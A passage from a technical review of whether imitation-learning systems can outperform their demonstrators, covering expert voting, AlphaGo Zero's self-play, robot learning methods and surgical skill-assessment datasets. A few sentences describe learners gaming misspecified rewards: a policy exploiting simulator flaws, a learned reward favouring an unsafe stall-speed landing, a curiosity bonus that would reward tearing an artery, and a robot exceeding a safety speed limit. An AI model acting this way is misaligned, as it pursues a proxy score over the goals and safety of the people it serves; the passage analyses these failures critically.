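Generalization was harder. A typical question required two steps, such as naming the currency of the country where someone was born, when one expert knew only the birthplace and another only the currency. A model trained on the single facts and 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts did know got nearly all the single facts right. It answered 34% of the new two-step questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common currency. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised this to 37%. When the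 model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues explain that writing down the country turns the problem into selection, since some expert knows the answer to each of the two simpler questions.

The gap between 34% and 60% suggests that a model can contain all the pieces of an answer without reliably putting them together. A robot's control policy might have similar trouble combining one surgeon's way of exposing the duct with another's way of handling a crossing artery. But Abreu and colleagues tested only language models and written facts, and it's unclear what the equivalent of written reasoning would be for a movement that takes a fraction of a second.

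### Experts who share a teacher

For elite groups, these results suggest a problem that neither paper studied. People at the top of a field have often trained at the same few institutions and may have learned the same mistakes there. Suppose a surgical school teaches the wrong response to 20% of situations, and its graduates are right 75% of the time in the rest, with independent errors. Each graduate is then right 60% of the time overall, like the experts in the earlier example. A vote among 101 independent experts would be right about 98% of the time, but a vote among 101 of these graduates could be right at most 80% of the time, because they would all give the same wrong answer in the situations the school got wrong.

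This is an inference from the arithmetic, and its importance depends on how many errors elite performers share. The chess data gives some reason for concern because variety fell as ratings rose, though a rating of 1500 is far below master level. Elite performers probably also make fewer random errors, so voting would have less to correct, and a larger part of the remaining errors may be common to all of them.

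An engineer could respond by recruiting demonstrators from different schools, even if some were slightly less skilled. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which diverse teams of Go programs beat uniform teams of stronger individual programs. However, Mandlekar and colleagues' robots did worse when they learned from six operators of mixed ability than when they learned from one experienced operator. Those robots had a few hundred demonstrations rather than a billion games, and had to choose continuous movements rather than pick from a short list of legal moves. Voting needs many answers to roughly the same question, and a small group of surgeons may not provide enough.

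Zhang and colleagues caution that transcendence through removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise. In their theory, the majority's choice is always something that at least some demonstrators already do. Abreu and colleagues likewise say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery".

Zhang and colleagues mention another way an imitator might surpass its data. The Decision Transformer method trains a model on recordings labelled with how well each one went, then prompts it for a better performance than any in the recordings. Because every recording needs a score, the system no longer learns from the experts' actions alone.

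### Learning Go from people and from itself

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. To build the Go program AlphaGo, the AI company DeepMind first trained a network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. According to Silver (2016), the self-play was meant to adjust the network towards "the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations when choosing a move. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

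Its successor used no human games. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned entirely from self-play. Its training repeated three steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by its current network.
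2. These simulations produce a probability q(a) for each move, which is usually a better guide than the network's own probability p(a). The program chooses its move from q.
3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to q, and so that its estimate *v* of the result moves closer to the actual result *z*.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the quantity that training minimizes is

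(z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a).

The second term is essentially the objective of behavioural cloning, with the program's own search as the expert. This expert improves along with its student, because a better network leads to a better search, whereas the skill in recorded human demonstrations is fixed.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games, mostly by amateurs. It predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one was beating it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up stronger. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, though the human-trained network's objective had given little weight to that task.

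A prediction test counts any move that differs from the human's as an error, even if it is better. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the better predictors performed worse because they relied on a misleading clue.

AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The two programs had different kinds of network, so the result can't be attributed to the training data alone. In tests on the same training data, each of two changes in network design added around 600 rating points. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master was closer to Zero in design and had first learned from human games, but it also used hand-designed features that Zero lacked. The comparison between identical networks is therefore the clearest evidence about the data, and it shows that amateur games were a worse guide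 than self-play. It doesn't show how a network would have done with an equally large collection of games by the world's best players.

Unlike a majority vote, self-play produced new solutions. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals play, and it later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It learned ladders only late in its training, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human beginners learn.

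### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draw a general argument from such results in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but argue that it probably cannot produce superhuman ability across many important tasks, because new discoveries are by definition missing from human data. They also say that human data good enough to improve strong systems is running out. They propose that AI systems generate their own data by acting and observing the results.

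One example is AlphaProof, a program that earned a medal-standard score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through trial and error, using a proof checker to identify the valid ones.

Silver and Sutton also warn that an imitator inherits its teachers' false assumptions. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by the actions of spirits. Only an experiment could have corrected this, because a vote among people of that time would have repeated the error. The same presumably applies to a mistaken surgical technique that every expert in a group has learned.

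Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before its results are known, because a system trained on such ratings can't find a strategy that the raters undervalue. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether people found a cake tasty rather than whether a chef approved of the recipe. Giving a surgical robot points for a fully closed duct would be a grounded reward.

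The chess results qualify the claim that imitators "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge." ChessFormer 1000 played well above the level of every individual it learned from, but it could do so because the knowledge existed somewhere in the group. Transcendence is therefore compatible with a limit on what the group as a whole can teach.

Silver and Sutton both now have a commercial stake in the argument. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports a $5 billion valuation for Silver's company, which aims to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton has founded a lab to build AI that learns in real time. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, covers a July 2026 talk in which Sutton said that AI systems should discover knowledge for themselves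 rather than have people build it in. He conceded that the design he proposes cannot yet be built, and that general AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

### Skills without an exact simulator

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) gave a practical reason for doing without human knowledge: it may be too expensive, unreliable or unavailable. All three apply to recordings of surgeons, but surgery largely lacks the features that made self-play possible in Go.

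AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules of Go, so it could compute the exact board position after any sequence of moves and score a finished game without error. This mattered during play as well as in training. The larger version had a rating of 5,185 with search, but the same network without search had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the program that beat Fan Hui. No comparable set of rules specifies how a particular patient's tissue will stretch, bleed or tear.

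The program also needed a lot of practice. The version trained for three days played 4.9 million games against itself, which is more than the number of gallbladder removals in the United States in six years. It started by playing random moves, and no hospital would let a robot learn surgery that way on patients.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge part of this problem. They say that earlier reinforcement learning systems did not progress from simulated problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world, but they expect systems that learn continuously in the real world to do so. They also say that learning from physical experience can go no faster than the physical events themselves. They do not discuss surgical robots or aircraft.

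Engineers could let a policy practise in an approximate simulator. This is more promising for flying than for surgery, because air around a wing is probably easier to model than living tissue. But any error in the simulator creates distribution shift when the policy moves to the real task. Trial and error may make such errors more harmful, since a policy trained to maximize reward can learn to rely on simulator flaws that increase it. Sutton doubts that simulators can be good enough. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed think the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep updating what it has learned.

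If that is right, a robot would have to do some of its learning on real patients or real flights, where its designers could allow only small departures from methods already known to be safe. As a compromise, the robot could learn as the original AlphaGo did, by copying people first and then improving on them. DeepMind later found that it could skip the copying in Go, but a surgical robot would still need demonstrations to make its first attempts safe enough for anyone to let it practise.

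## Robot experiments in which the learner outperforms its demonstrator

A majority vote helps only when demonstrators make different mistakes, and AlphaGo Zero's self-play needed the exact rules of the game. Robots rarely have either advantage, so engineers who want a robot to outperform its teacher usually add something to the recorded demonstrations. They might rank the recordings, list quantities the robot should keep small, or let the robot practise and score its attempts. These additions help define what counts as better, and the demonstrator might disagree with that definition.

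### Ranking the attempts

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so a robot that maximizes this reward ends up performing much like the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, learned a reward from a ranking instead. In their method, T-REX, a neural network gives every situation a reward, and J is the sum of those rewards over an attempt. The predicted probability that attempt B is better than attempt A is

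exp(J_B) / (exp(J_A) + exp(J_B)).

Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the given ranking. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would give every comparison a probability of 50%.

Suppose an instructor ranks a student pilot's three landings from worst to best, and their touchdown speeds were 80, 75 and 70 knots. If the learned reward is −w times the speed, the predicted chance that the 75-knot landing ranks above the 80-knot one is 73% for w = 0.2 and 99% for w = 1, so training increases w. The reward keeps rising as the speed drops below 70 knots. At w = 1, touching down at 65 knots scores 5 points more than at 70, and the instructor may well agree that it is better. Touching down at 40 knots scores 30 points more, but a plane that stalls at 50 would drop before it slowed to that speed. The ranking is correct, and more landings between 70 and 80 knots would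 not reveal the problem.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Atari games and simulated walking robots, and it often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. For the walking robots, the researchers trained a program on the true score, saved 100 versions of it along the way, and used recordings from only the worst 9 to 40 as demonstrations. Because they used the same score to train the demonstrators, rank the recordings and judge the learner, nobody could disagree about what "better" meant.

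Recordings of experts seldom come with a ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), Brown, Goo and Niekum produced one automatically with a method called D-REX. They cloned the demonstrator, added increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumed that more noise meant worse performance. *Imitating the Imperfect* points out that this may not hold in complex tasks. For example, a few random jumps might have helped the cloned Super Mario player that got stuck on obstacles. The assumption also favors the demonstrator's bad habits, because noise disrupts them along with everything else, so the attempts that show them most clearly rank highest.

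Both methods train a policy on a fixed reward, which may be badly wrong when the policy reaches situations unlike any in the recordings. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) trained T-REX on a simulated moon landing. The demonstrations scored 113 on average, and the learned policy scored −171. When human players supplied the demonstrations, the averages were 173 and −569. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX outperformed the demonstrations, scoring 1,335 against their 858. It scored 2,657 when the researchers restricted its reward to a short list of relevant quantities.

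A learner needs a more accurate reward to outperform an elite demonstrator than a weaker one. If the best possible score is 100 and the learner loses 15 points because its reward is slightly wrong, it still beats a demonstrator who scores 70, but not one who scores 95.

### Demonstrators limited by the controls

Some demonstrators know what to do but cannot show it with the equipment they have. With a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time, a person has to move the arm across, then forward, then down, although the arm could do all three at once. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, developed a method for such cases:

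1. A network learns to estimate how close each situation is to the goal. A situation *k* steps before the end of a demonstration gets the value δᵏ, where δ is below 1, so the value rises to 1 at the goal. The robot's reward for each step is the increase in this value, whichever action produced it.
2. The robot attempts the task. For each situation it reaches, the network makes several estimates with random parts of itself switched off. If these vary no more than they do on the demonstrations, the method treats the situation as familiar.
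3. When an attempt leaves familiar situations and later returns to them, the method fills in values for the steps between.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on these rewards, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 40 steps from the goal, takes six steps of its own, and rejoins the path 10 steps from the goal. The method treats the five situations in between as 35, 30, 25, 20 and 15 steps from the goal, so each step of the shortcut counts as five of the demonstrator's. An earlier version gave unfamiliar situations values near zero, which discouraged shortcuts.

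In a simple grid world, the demonstrators could move only horizontally and vertically, and they followed the top row and then the right-hand column. The robot could also move diagonally, and its method was the only one tested that found the diagonal route. In a simulated maze, where demonstrators could use only a tenth of the robot's maximum acceleration, the method succeeded every time and took 100 steps on average. Its earlier version took 113, and behavioural cloning succeeded in only 12% of attempts. The researchers also used joystick demonstrations to train a policy in simulation to pick up and place an object, then ran it on a real arm. It took 12 seconds, compared with 100 for a cloned policy, which makes it about eight times faster, although the paper describes it as ten times faster.

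Li and colleagues measured success mainly by how long the task took, and the person with the joystick would presumably accept that measure, since few people would choose to move one axis at a time. But the method cannot distinguish a limit of the equipment from a deliberate choice. If the demonstrators in the grid had gone round the edge to avoid something in the middle, the recordings would have looked the same, and the reward would have favoured the same shortcut. Li and colleagues also mention safety as a reason for restricting demonstrators, and someone who set a speed limit for that reason would not consider it an improvement if the robot finished sooner by exceeding the limit.

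### Rewarding what is new

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, encourage the learner to explore. Their method, ILDE, starts with a common form of imitation learning in which a network learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner earns reward when its behaviour looks like the expert's. ILDE adds two bonuses to this reward. The first is for situations and actions that have been rare in the learner's own attempts. The second is for outcomes that a model trained on the demonstrations failed to predict, which favours events the demonstrations do not cover.

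ILDE outperformed the experts on Atari games and simulated robots with fewer demonstrations than earlier methods used. Zhao and colleagues proved that a theoretical version approaches the best compromise between imitation and novelty, but they only conjecture that this compromise leads to scores above the expert's. They also acknowledge that curiosity can make a learner pursue something the demonstrations do not imply.

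Curiosity suits many video games because the designers put points in new places, and a player who dies returns to a familiar start. It would suit surgery much less well, because a model trained on operations that went well would not predict a torn artery, so the second bonus would reward the robot for tearing one.

### Aiming for good enough

Shah and colleagues begin with the idea that people often aim for an acceptable result instead of the best possible one, a habit the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A novice who lands a spacecraft intact may be content even if the flight was slow and jerky. If the learner does at least as well as the novice on everything the novice might care about, the novice should find its performance acceptable too, so the learner does not need to work out exactly what the novice was trying to maximize.

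The engineer first lists costs *f*, such as the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. Subdominance measures how far an attempt ξ is from beating a demonstration ξ′ by a set margin on every cost:

Σ max(0, αₖ(fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ′)) + 1), summed over the costs *k*.

The margin for each cost is 1/αₖ, so with α = 0.5 per metre, the learner has to land two metres closer to the pad than the demonstrator to meet it. If the demonstrator landed four metres away, a landing one metre away adds nothing to the subdominance, one at three metres adds 0.5, and one at five metres adds 1.5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to reduce the average subdominance. Demonstrations that the learner beats by the full margin on every cost add nothing to that average, so better demonstrations have more influence.

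An attempt with zero subdominance scores lower than the demonstration on every listed measure, so it is better overall however the demonstrator weighs them. Nobody needs to infer the weights, which removes one source of ambiguity about the reward. The guarantee requires the list to be complete and less to always be better on each measure. If the demonstrator also cared about fuel and the engineer left it out, the learner could use any amount of it.

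A policy can score highly and still be unacceptable to a demonstrator, as one of Shah and colleagues' tests shows. T-REX balanced a pole on a moving cart almost perfectly, scoring 199 against the demonstrations' average of 116. But it moved the cart from side to side far more than the demonstrators had, so it almost never matched a demonstration on every cost. The policy would satisfy a demonstrator who cared only about the pole, but one who also wanted a steady cart might reject it.

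The researchers also measured how often each method matched or beat a demonstration on every cost, divided by how often one demonstration did so against another. On the simulated moon landing, this ratio was 1.03 for the main version of their method and zero for both T-REX and behavioural cloning. On a simulated walking robot, however, behavioural cloning did better, with a ratio of 8.73 compared with 1.44 for the main version.

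The evidence from people is more limited. Non-expert players recorded moon landings with a game controller, averaging 173 points with a best of 303. The main version of the method scored 193, above the players' average but well below the best. The other four versions scored between −487 and 6. Acceptability was calculated from the listed costs, so it does not show whether any player would have been satisfied.

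The approach would be harder to apply to elite performers. They presumably have higher standards than novices, and they may differ in how they trade off goals such as speed and gentleness. A robot could be certain of satisfying both a fast surgeon and a gentle one only if it were faster than the first and gentler than the second.

### Running the same movements faster

People controlling a robot remotely tend to move slowly, and a cloned policy copies their pace. Playing its movements back faster often fails because the arm no longer follows the same path. In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed both the policy and the controller, the software that turns target positions into motor forces.

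During recording, the controller usually pulls the arm gently towards the position the operator commands. This makes the robot comfortable to operate, but the arm lags behind the commands. Suppose it trails by one centimetre at normal speed. A policy trained on the commands learns to compensate by aiming one centimetre ahead. At twice the speed the lag might be two centimetres, and a gripper reaching for a cup would close beside it. SAIL instead trains the policy on the positions the arm actually reached, and uses a stiffer controller that follows them closely.

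SAIL also slows down for complex movements and whenever the gripper opens or closes. It keeps each new plan consistent with the last one, unless the arm has strayed too far for the old plan to be a useful guide. The robot follows its previous plan while the policy computes the next, so computing time limits its speed. If a new plan takes 0.2 seconds to compute and provides ten usable steps, each step must last more than 0.02 seconds or the robot will run out of instructions.

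In five simulated tasks, success rates stayed within five percentage points of those at the original speed. The robot lifted an object almost four times as fast as the demonstrators, but it was only 1.18 times as fast at fitting a square nut onto a rod, which requires precision. On real robots, Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues compared SAIL with a similar policy that they had simply sped up, giving each ten attempts per task:

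| Task | SAIL's speed relative to the demonstrations | SAIL's successes | Successes of the sped-up policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 1.76 | 4 | 1 |
| Wiping a board | 3.26 | 7 | 9 |
| Baking | 2.54 | 10 | 9 |
| Folding cloth | 2.22 | 3 | 1 |
| Plating fruit | 2.67 | 8 | 6 |
| Packing chicken | 2.30 | 9 | 4 |
| Serving with two arms | 2.39 | 7 | 4 |

Altogether, SAIL succeeded in 48 of 70 attempts and the sped-up policy in 34. The speeds count only successful attempts. The paper's headline figure, 3.2 times the demonstrators' speed, comes from wiping the board. This was the only task where SAIL succeeded less often than the sped-up policy. Ten attempts are too few to conclude that SAIL is worse at it, but the researchers suspect that the stiff controller could not adjust to constant contact with the board at high speed. In the simulation, a fast-moving arm sometimes threw a can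 out of the workspace.

The remote controls probably slowed the operators down, so they might welcome the extra speed. But elite performers often have a reason for their pace. A surgeon may stretch tissue slowly to avoid tearing it, or hold still for a few seconds after placing a clip to check for leaks. During that pause the surgeon makes no complex movement and does not open or close anything, so SAIL's rules would probably not mark it as critical, and the robot would rush through it.

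### Practice after imitation

The robotics company Physical Intelligence lets its robots practise after they have learned from demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method called RECAP for training a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. After the model has learned a task from demonstrations, RECAP repeats three steps:

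1. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The underlying reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty for failure.
3. Each recorded action gets a label, positive or negative, depending on whether it improved the outlook by more than a set amount. The model trains on all the recordings with these labels, and in use the engineers always ask it for positive actions.

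If the network predicts 300 more steps, and 50 steps later predicts 220, the expected total has fallen to 270, so those movements saved 30 steps. If the new prediction were 280, they would have lost 30. The model can therefore learn from a good movement in a failed attempt and discount a bad one in a successful attempt, which it could not do if engineers deleted the failures. Human corrections always count as positive, although Amin and colleagues concede that even expert operators do not always correct well.

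Two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took more practice, with 960 attempts per round. Output fell after the first round but reached double its starting level after the second. Practice also more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry. *Physical AI* notes that working in rounds lets engineers test each new version on the robot before it collects more data.

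In another test, Amin and colleagues changed the definition of success so that a folded T-shirt counted only if its collar was centred and facing up. Each attempt began with the shirt in a position from which the earlier model often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time with no new demonstrations. The people who marked the attempts decided what counted as better, regardless of what the original demonstrators preferred, so the robot gets no reward for anything they do not check, such as whether it stretches the fabric.

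Amin and colleagues mainly compare their model with versions that had not practised on the robot, so their results do not show whether it outperformed its human demonstrators. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *RL Token*, another paper from Physical Intelligence. They leave the large model unchanged and train a small network to adjust its proposed movements, with a penalty for large changes. The only reward is a person's judgment of whether the attempt succeeded. Within a few hours of practice, success at a difficult screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the hardest part of some tasks became up to three times faster. The tasks included plugging in chargers and network cables, and on some of them the robot became faster than expert operators controlling it remotely.

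The robot did beat its demonstrators, but they had to work through its arms and cameras. Like the people with the joystick, they would probably have been much quicker with their own hands. The result therefore does not show that the robot is better than people at plugging in a cable.

Commercial users are more likely to take their standard from the production line. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* sets a target of 99.9% success at human or superhuman speed, which allows one failure in a thousand attempts. The T-shirt robot's 97% success rate means thirty failures in a thousand. Humanoid also argues that a model that copies demonstrations cannot exceed the demonstrator's speed or quality. SAIL is a counterexample for speed, since its policy learned only from demonstrations, and the low-temperature chess models are a counterexample for quality.

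Practice of this kind mostly refines what a robot already does. Amin and colleagues describe RECAP's exploration as fairly basic, because it relies on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions. Xu and colleagues deliberately keep the robot close to movements it learned by imitation. Robots trained by either method are unlikely to depart as far from human technique as AlphaGo Zero did.

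Physical Intelligence has since introduced a more general model, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026 it made its latest models available through a beta online service, where users can fine-tune them and run them on their own robots. Kyle Vedder, one of the researchers behind π0.7, predicts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robotics will develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. In simulation, a robot could try unusual movements without breaking anything, but its engineers would have to write a definition of success that the simulator can check.

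## Tests on surgeons the model has not seen

The most direct tests of generalization to new people come from skill assessment models, and for more than a decade many of those tests have used recordings of the same eight surgeons.

### Eight surgeons and two ways of testing

The eight surgeons appear in JIGSAWS, a public dataset from Johns Hopkins University and Intuitive Surgical, the company that makes the da Vinci surgical robot. They used a da Vinci on a laboratory bench to suture, tie knots and pass a needle through rings, repeating each task about five times. The dataset contains 39 recordings of suturing, 36 of knot tying and 28 of needle passing. Each recording combines video with measurements of how the instruments and hand controls moved, taken 30 times a second. A surgeon scored every recording from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including respect for tissue and the quality of the final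 product.

Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026) trained seven networks to predict those scores for suturing and tested each in two ways in *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*. In the leave-one-supertrial-out test, each network learned from about 31 recordings and rated eight more by the same people. In the leave-one-user-out test, it learned from about 34 recordings and rated about five by someone new. The table gives the rank correlation between the network's scores and the human scores. A correlation of 1 means that both put the recordings in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

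| Network | Data | Known surgeons | New surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network without memory | Video | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Image network with memory | Video | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Video | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Network with memory | Motion | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | Motion | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Network with memory | Both | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Transformer | Both | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The average fell from 0.78 for known surgeons to 0.57 for new ones, though these figures are rough because there were only eight test surgeons. The networks had slightly more recordings to learn from when the test surgeon was new, so a shortage of recordings cannot explain the drop. The image network without memory was the best of the seven at rating known surgeons but the second worst at rating new ones, so a developer who relied on the test with known surgeons would have chosen badly. Adding memory to that network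 removed nearly all of its drop, but the network with memory that used both kinds of data still fell by 0.19. Hu and colleagues also cite a video transformer by Guo and colleagues that scored 0.87 on known surgeons and 0.75 on new ones.

### How a model can score well by recognizing the surgeon

JIGSAWS has a second set of labels, based on experience. Yanik, Schwaitzberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *One-shot domain adaptation in video-based assessment of surgical skills* that surgeons with less than 10 hours of experience count as novices and those with more than 100 as experts. This gives four novices, two intermediates and two experts.

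Each surgeon has the same label in every recording, so a model that only identified which of the eight was operating would score 100% on new repetitions by those surgeons. It could only give a ninth surgeon the label of whichever known surgeon looked most similar. A model could plausibly learn to identify surgeons, since the personal chess models could tell hundreds of players apart.

*Systematic review of machine learning applications using nonoptical motion tracking in surgery* (Carciumaru, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers 84 studies, in which JIGSAWS appears 26 times. The highest accuracies it lists for rating skill on JIGSAWS, between 98% and 100%, all come from studies that used the leave-one-supertrial-out test. Two other methods were tested with both leave-one-supertrial-out and leave-one-user-out, but the review gives only one accuracy range for each, roughly 70% to 90% and 61% to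 96%, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy differed between known and new surgeons. Of the 32 studies that the review classes purely as skill assessment, five are listed as using a leave-one-user-out test. At least two others recorded each person only once, so any recording they held back for testing came from someone the model had not seen.

A gap between the two tests does not prove that a model was recognizing people. A new surgeon may use a good technique that the other seven did not, and a model that learned good suturing from those seven could misjudge it. The leave-one-user-out test is also especially hard with JIGSAWS, because when one of the two experts is held out, the model has to learn what expert performance looks like from the other.

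The same problem affects a third test by Hu and colleagues. To find out whose recordings are most useful for training, they trained networks on recordings with a particular score and tested them on recordings at each skill level. Networks trained on the lowest-scoring recordings did worst, while those trained on the highest-scoring ones did well on similarly skilled performances and less well on weaker ones. The researchers suggest that skilled surgeons follow a more consistent pattern, which would favour learning from elite performers. But they divided the recordings by score and not by surgeon, so the same skilled surgeon could appear in both training and testing. They also caution that some of their findings may be specific to such a small dataset.

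### What repeated recordings are worth

Five recordings of one surgeon contain less information about surgeons in general than one recording each of five surgeons. The effective sample size estimates how many recordings by different people would be worth as much as the ones in a dataset:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here *n* is the total number of recordings, *m* is the number per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's recordings are to each other. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than recordings of different people, and every recording counts in full. If ρ is 1, each person's recordings are all alike, and only the number of people counts.

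For suturing in JIGSAWS, *n* is 39 and *m* is about 5. With an assumed ρ of 0.5, the 39 recordings are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. That figure would be 22 if ρ were 0.2, and between 9 and 10 if ρ were 0.8. Recording the same people more often soon stops helping, because the effective size can never exceed the number of people divided by ρ. At ρ = 0.5, eight surgeons could never provide the equivalent of more than 16 independent recordings, however often they were recorded. At the same ρ, the 18,000 demonstrations in ImitateCholec, which came from two people, would be equivalent to about four. The formula describes how precisely a sample can estimate an average, so it is only a rough guide to what a neural network can learn.

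Most studies of surgical motion have few participants. Carciumaru and colleagues found that 40 experiments used data from at least 10 people, and only 14 used data from at least 25. The three largest had 117, 67 and 52 participants.

### Larger datasets, mostly of learners

Funke, Bodenstedt and colleagues (2026) describe two larger datasets in *A benchmark for video-based laparoscopic skill analysis and assessment*. Their own, LASANA, contains 1,270 videos of 70 people practising keyhole surgery in a training box. An earlier one, AIxSuture, has 314 videos of 157 people suturing in simulated open surgery.

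| Dataset and task | People | Recordings | Effective size if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JIGSAWS, suturing | 8 | 39 | 13 |
| LASANA, suturing and knot tying | 70 | 314 | 114 |
| AIxSuture, suturing | 157 | 314 | 209 |

Both datasets contain recordings of people while they were learning. AIxSuture has one video of each person before training and one after. In LASANA, 58 of the 70 people were medical students, whom the researchers recorded up to six times during and after a course. The other 12 were clinicians with varying experience. Recording learners helps with testing because each student appears at several skill levels, so a model gains less from recognizing the student. But the datasets contain little information about the difference between a good surgeon and an outstanding one.

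Funke and colleagues trained a network on LASANA and tested it only on people who were absent from the training data. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

| Task | Two human raters | Network, video only | Network, video and its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects between pegs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Cutting a circle from gauze | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
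| Cutting the outer of two balloons | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Suturing and knot tying | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The network did well on new surgeons, but these results do not mean that it judges skill better than a person does. The researchers compared it with the average of three raters, which is less noisy than any one rater's opinion. They also put the videos that raters disagreed about most into the training set, which made the test easier than real use would be.

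The jump to 0.96 for suturing came from giving the network the video's length. Length and skill rating had a rank correlation of −0.91, so sorting the videos by length alone would put them in nearly the right order. Funke and colleagues warn that a network may use length as a shortcut instead of learning to recognize skilled work. Speed is a reasonable sign of skill among students, who get faster as they improve. It is less reliable when someone sacrifices care for speed, and people who cut the gauze faster tended to cut it less precisely.

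### New tasks and very few examples

A surgical model may also have to handle a new task. *Evaluating the Task Generalization of Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Hutchinson, Reyes and colleagues, 2023) combined JIGSAWS with two other datasets, for a total of six bench tasks performed by 28 people. Its networks identify what a surgeon is doing at each moment but do not rate the surgeon's skill. The researchers tested the networks on new people and then on tasks left out of the training data.

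A network tested on a new person performing a task it had trained on correctly identified basic movements, such as grasping, pushing and releasing, in between 52% and 75% of moments. When the network had trained only on the other five tasks, accuracy was between 33% and 58%. The drop in accuracy ranged from 11 percentage points for placing peas on pegs to 30 for knot tying.

Networks generalized less well when recognizing larger units of action. A network trained on suturing recognized 85% of suturing gestures by new people, but one trained only on needle passing recognized 49% of them. A network trained on both tasks recognized 7% of knot-tying gestures. It had little chance of doing better, because almost all the gestures in knot tying are absent from the other two tasks.

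Networks often did better on a new task if their training data included other tasks from the same dataset. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that the same people performed these tasks, so training on those people may have helped. They add that some other feature of the dataset could be responsible.

Another approach is to train a model on several tasks and then adapt it to a new one with a few labelled examples. Yanik and colleagues did this with as little as one example of each skill level, and their model separated surgeons from residents in keyhole suturing with 99.5% accuracy. It could not have done this by recognizing all 18 participants, since it had labelled examples from at most two of them. But the two groups were easy to tell apart, because the residents had no expertise in keyhole surgery and every surgeon had at least a year's experience of the training programme.

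On the three JIGSAWS tasks, the model distinguished three skill levels with 63% to 69% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 84% for knot tying with 16 examples per level. Yanik and colleagues counted the views from two cameras as separate samples, but the two expert surgeons still provided only about 20. Most of the experts' samples therefore served as examples, and the model may have been tested on the other camera's views of the same performances.

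The researchers also applied their model to 15 real gallbladder removals, of which raters considered 12 unsatisfactory and three satisfactory. They gave the model one example of each and tested it on the other 13. Its average accuracy was 87%, using the best of 100 repetitions, while calling every operation unsatisfactory would have given 85%.

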